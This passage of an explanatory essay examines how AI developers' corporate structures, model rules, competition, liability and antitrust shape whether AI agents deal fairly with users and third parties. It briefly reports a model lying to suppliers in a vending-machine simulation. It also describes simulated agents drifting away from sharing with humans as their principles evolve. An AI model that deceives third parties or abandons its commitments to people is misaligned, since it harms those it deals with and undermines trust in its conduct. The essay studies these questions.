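The legal safeguards were also weaker than they looked. OpenAI capped investors' profits at up to 100 times what they put in, but for Microsoft's $13 billion the cap would have been $1.3 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Courts rarely second-guess how directors strike that balance, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over it, which excludes customers, even those the company's agent has misled.

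### The structures today

OpenAI has since reorganised, but its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the commercial business. The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A special share lets it control the board even if it sells its 26 per cent stake, according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. That makes its legal control secure, but the foundation has more to give away when OpenAI earns more, so it isn't a disinterested judge of how much profit to give up. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reported that in September 2026 Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing and gave safety as the reason.

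Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees vote on directors but have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust elected four of the seven directors before the listing. Under the new arrangement, described in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three more. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of those shareholders' votes. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The trust can therefore no longer choose a majority of the board by itself.

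*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would gain control only after enough founders leave. Suppliers have also increased their stakes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom, which provides computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of shares at the listing, and Google bought about $10 billion. The groups that the Harvard chapter raised concerns about therefore remain powerful.

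The founders' votes protect Anthropic against the hostile bidder in Hart and Zingales's example, so restraint depends largely on what the founders want. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces what they personally gain from profit. But Mowshowitz estimates that the company has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments and $131 billion in hand, so it needs a great deal of revenue whatever its founders prefer.

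It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic is meeting its public purpose. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures progress towards five goals, including sharing AI's benefits with everyone, but the company set its own definition of success. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### What the companies tell their models

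Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on how their models should treat the company's revenue. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. Claude may consider whether an action would expose Anthropic to legal, financial or reputational harm, but otherwise it should give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 similarly barred its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself.

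These rules restrain the developer's profit motive but not the deployer's. A shop can still tell either company's model to maximise the shop's profit.

Anthropic and OpenAI both give some protection to people other than the user. Anthropic expects Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and the five values in OpenAI's latest Model Spec include harm minimisation and care. Neither company sets a numerical weight for third parties' interests. Claude also doesn't always follow Anthropic's rule, since Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation.

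### When competition serves users

Competition might make up for the companies' motives. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that a user can do almost as well with several biased models as with one that wants exactly what she wants. The main condition is that her interests are close to a weighted average of the models' interests:

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

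Here u(a, y) is the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is its value to model i or the company behind it. The weights wᵢ can't be negative, c is any constant, and ε is the largest error.

For example, say a doctor consults two medical models with different sponsors. Each model scores treatments by how good they are, but adds a bonus of 4 to its sponsor's drug. Neither model shares the doctor's aims, but when their scores are averaged, each drug gets a bonus of 2. This doesn't change which drug ranks higher, so the condition holds exactly. Now add the option of prescribing nothing. Neither sponsor profits from that, so the average favours both drugs over no drug by 2. Competition can cancel biases that point in different directions, but not one that all the companies share.

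In one version of the theory, the user evaluates all the models and then picks one. If she would do better with a perfectly aligned model, any company could win her over by offering one. When no company wants to, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one an aligned model would produce. The user's interests are an average of the companies' interests, so she also does at least as well with the model she picked. When the average is only approximate, she loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned model.

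Collina and colleagues tested the condition by writing 100 variations of a prompt for rating films and treating each as a separate model. Measured against real people's ratings, the best weighted average of the 100 had a squared error more than 70 per cent lower than that of the best single variation. A simple average did worse than the best single variation. This shows that different errors can cancel out, but prompts all written to imitate an ordinary viewer are a poor stand-in for companies with different commercial interests.

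The theory assumes that the user knows how each model will behave and can work out which serves her best. In Project Deal, people could not reliably tell which agent had got them better terms. The theory also assumes that companies care about what the user ends up doing, and it leaves out any fee they earn from being chosen. Most importantly for cooperation, the competition it describes protects only the user. If the user is a shop that wants to maximise its profit, competition gives it a better agent for doing so, and the shop's customers may be worse off.

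### Which principles survive

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies people who depend on AI agents they don't choose. In its model, half the agents farm barley and half farm hops, and they have to trade in pairs to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Farms that invest more take over more of the farms that fail, and the farms they take over inherit their written principles. Sending more beer to humans therefore slows a farm's growth.

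The agents can see each other's principles before they trade, so generous agents can refuse to trade with selfish ones. If they do, selfish agents can trade only with one another, so they grow in proportion to their share of the population, *u*. Generous agents grow in proportion to (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*), where *s* is the share of their beer that they send to humans. If they send half, they grow faster than selfish agents only while fewer than a third of the agents are selfish.

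A few selfish newcomers will therefore fail, but principles keep changing, and sooner or later the selfish share will pass a third by chance. Returning to generosity is harder, because generous agents have the advantage only when they make up more than two thirds of the population. Chassang calculates how often each type prevails in the long run when changes are rare and equally likely in both directions. With ten farms and *s* at one half, the whole population is generous only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

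His solution is "pragmatic" agents, whose behavior depends on how common they are. When they form a large enough majority, they share with humans and refuse selfish partners. Otherwise, they behave selfishly and wait. Under suitable conditions, a population of pragmatic and selfish agents spends at least half its time in a state where every agent is pragmatic and shares.

Chassang also ran the game with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna making the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. In each simulation, all the farms began with the same principles, including one to return at least half their beer to humans. The model revised each farm's principles after every round to improve its results, with a one in four chance of rewriting one of them from scratch. The table gives averages over ten simulations for each set of principles.

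| Starting principles | Successful trades | Beer produced | Beer sent to humans | Share sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Share, and refuse selfish partners | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic | 77% | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Refusing selfish partners helped humans, but adding the stricter rule did not clearly help them more, because the farms turned down so many trades that they made less beer. The pragmatic principles did best, though their effect also faded. With the other three, farms were sending humans only about 6 per cent of their beer by the last 20 rounds. Chassang used high rates of turnover and revision to save money, so the simulation doesn't show how fast principles would erode in a real economy.

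The results depend on agents being able to see one another's principles, which is far from possible with today's models. They require many separate producers, because an agent that can make everything itself doesn't need to trade. They also assume that humans have no control after writing the first principles, so they can't switch off selfish agents or buy from generous ones.

The two theories reach different conclusions about competition because they differ in who chooses. In the theory of Collina and colleagues, companies compete for the user, so they have a reason to serve her interests. In Chassang's, agents compete for resources, and humans have nothing to offer in return for what they consume. Customers who can compare agents are closer to the situation Collina and colleagues describe. Someone facing an agent that another company chose is closer to Chassang's, unless she can refuse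 to deal with it. In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, competition increased cooperation because the rules had made cooperation profitable.

### Liability and pay

The law can make it expensive for a company to harm the other party. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but similar awards to thousands of customers would give a company a selfish reason to want an honest agent.

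Liability gives a stronger reason to cooperate when more victims claim. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3 instead of 2, and the cooperator gets 0 instead of 2. If the victim recovers the full loss from the defector with probability *q*, the defector expects 3 − 2*q*, compared with 2 for cooperating. Liability therefore deters defection only if more than half of victims recover their losses. People who don't notice a loss won't claim for it. Driving a hard bargain is usually legal, so liability is better at discouraging lies than at improving the terms of a deal.

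The Harvard chapter suggests changing what employees and investors earn. Employees could receive more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if it didn't. A company could also issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission. Few investors may want such bonds. The same tools could reward fair treatment of customers, but somebody would have to measure it, and the chapter warns against leaving that to a board that has itself drifted towards profit.

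### Procurement, standards and antitrust

Large buyers can set conditions that individual customers can't. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US government agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order did not concern cooperation, but a government or a large retailer could likewise buy only agents that deal honestly with suppliers and the public. A buyer of that size could also afford the testing that Collina and colleagues assume in their theory.

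A common standard would address the fear of losing business to less scrupulous rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that the company will let in outside evaluators unilaterally, but will take the other steps in its plan for "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry does. This resembles Chassang's pragmatic principle and has the same weakness, which is that no company starts if they all wait for a majority.

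Companies could agree to adopt cooperative objectives at the same time, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on, even for a good cause. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected this defence. Developers who agreed to hold back a profitable but harmful feature could face a similar challenge. To agree on how their agents should bargain, they might also have to share information that would help them fix prices.

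Chassang's method of enforcement has its own legal problem. A company is usually free to avoid selfish agents on its own, but competitors who agree to shut them out are organising a boycott. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of clothing makers that refused to sell to shops stocking copies of its members' designs.

Governments can remove the need for companies to reach an agreement by imposing the same rule on all of them, as they do with limits on car emissions. But companies may then do only the legal minimum. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.
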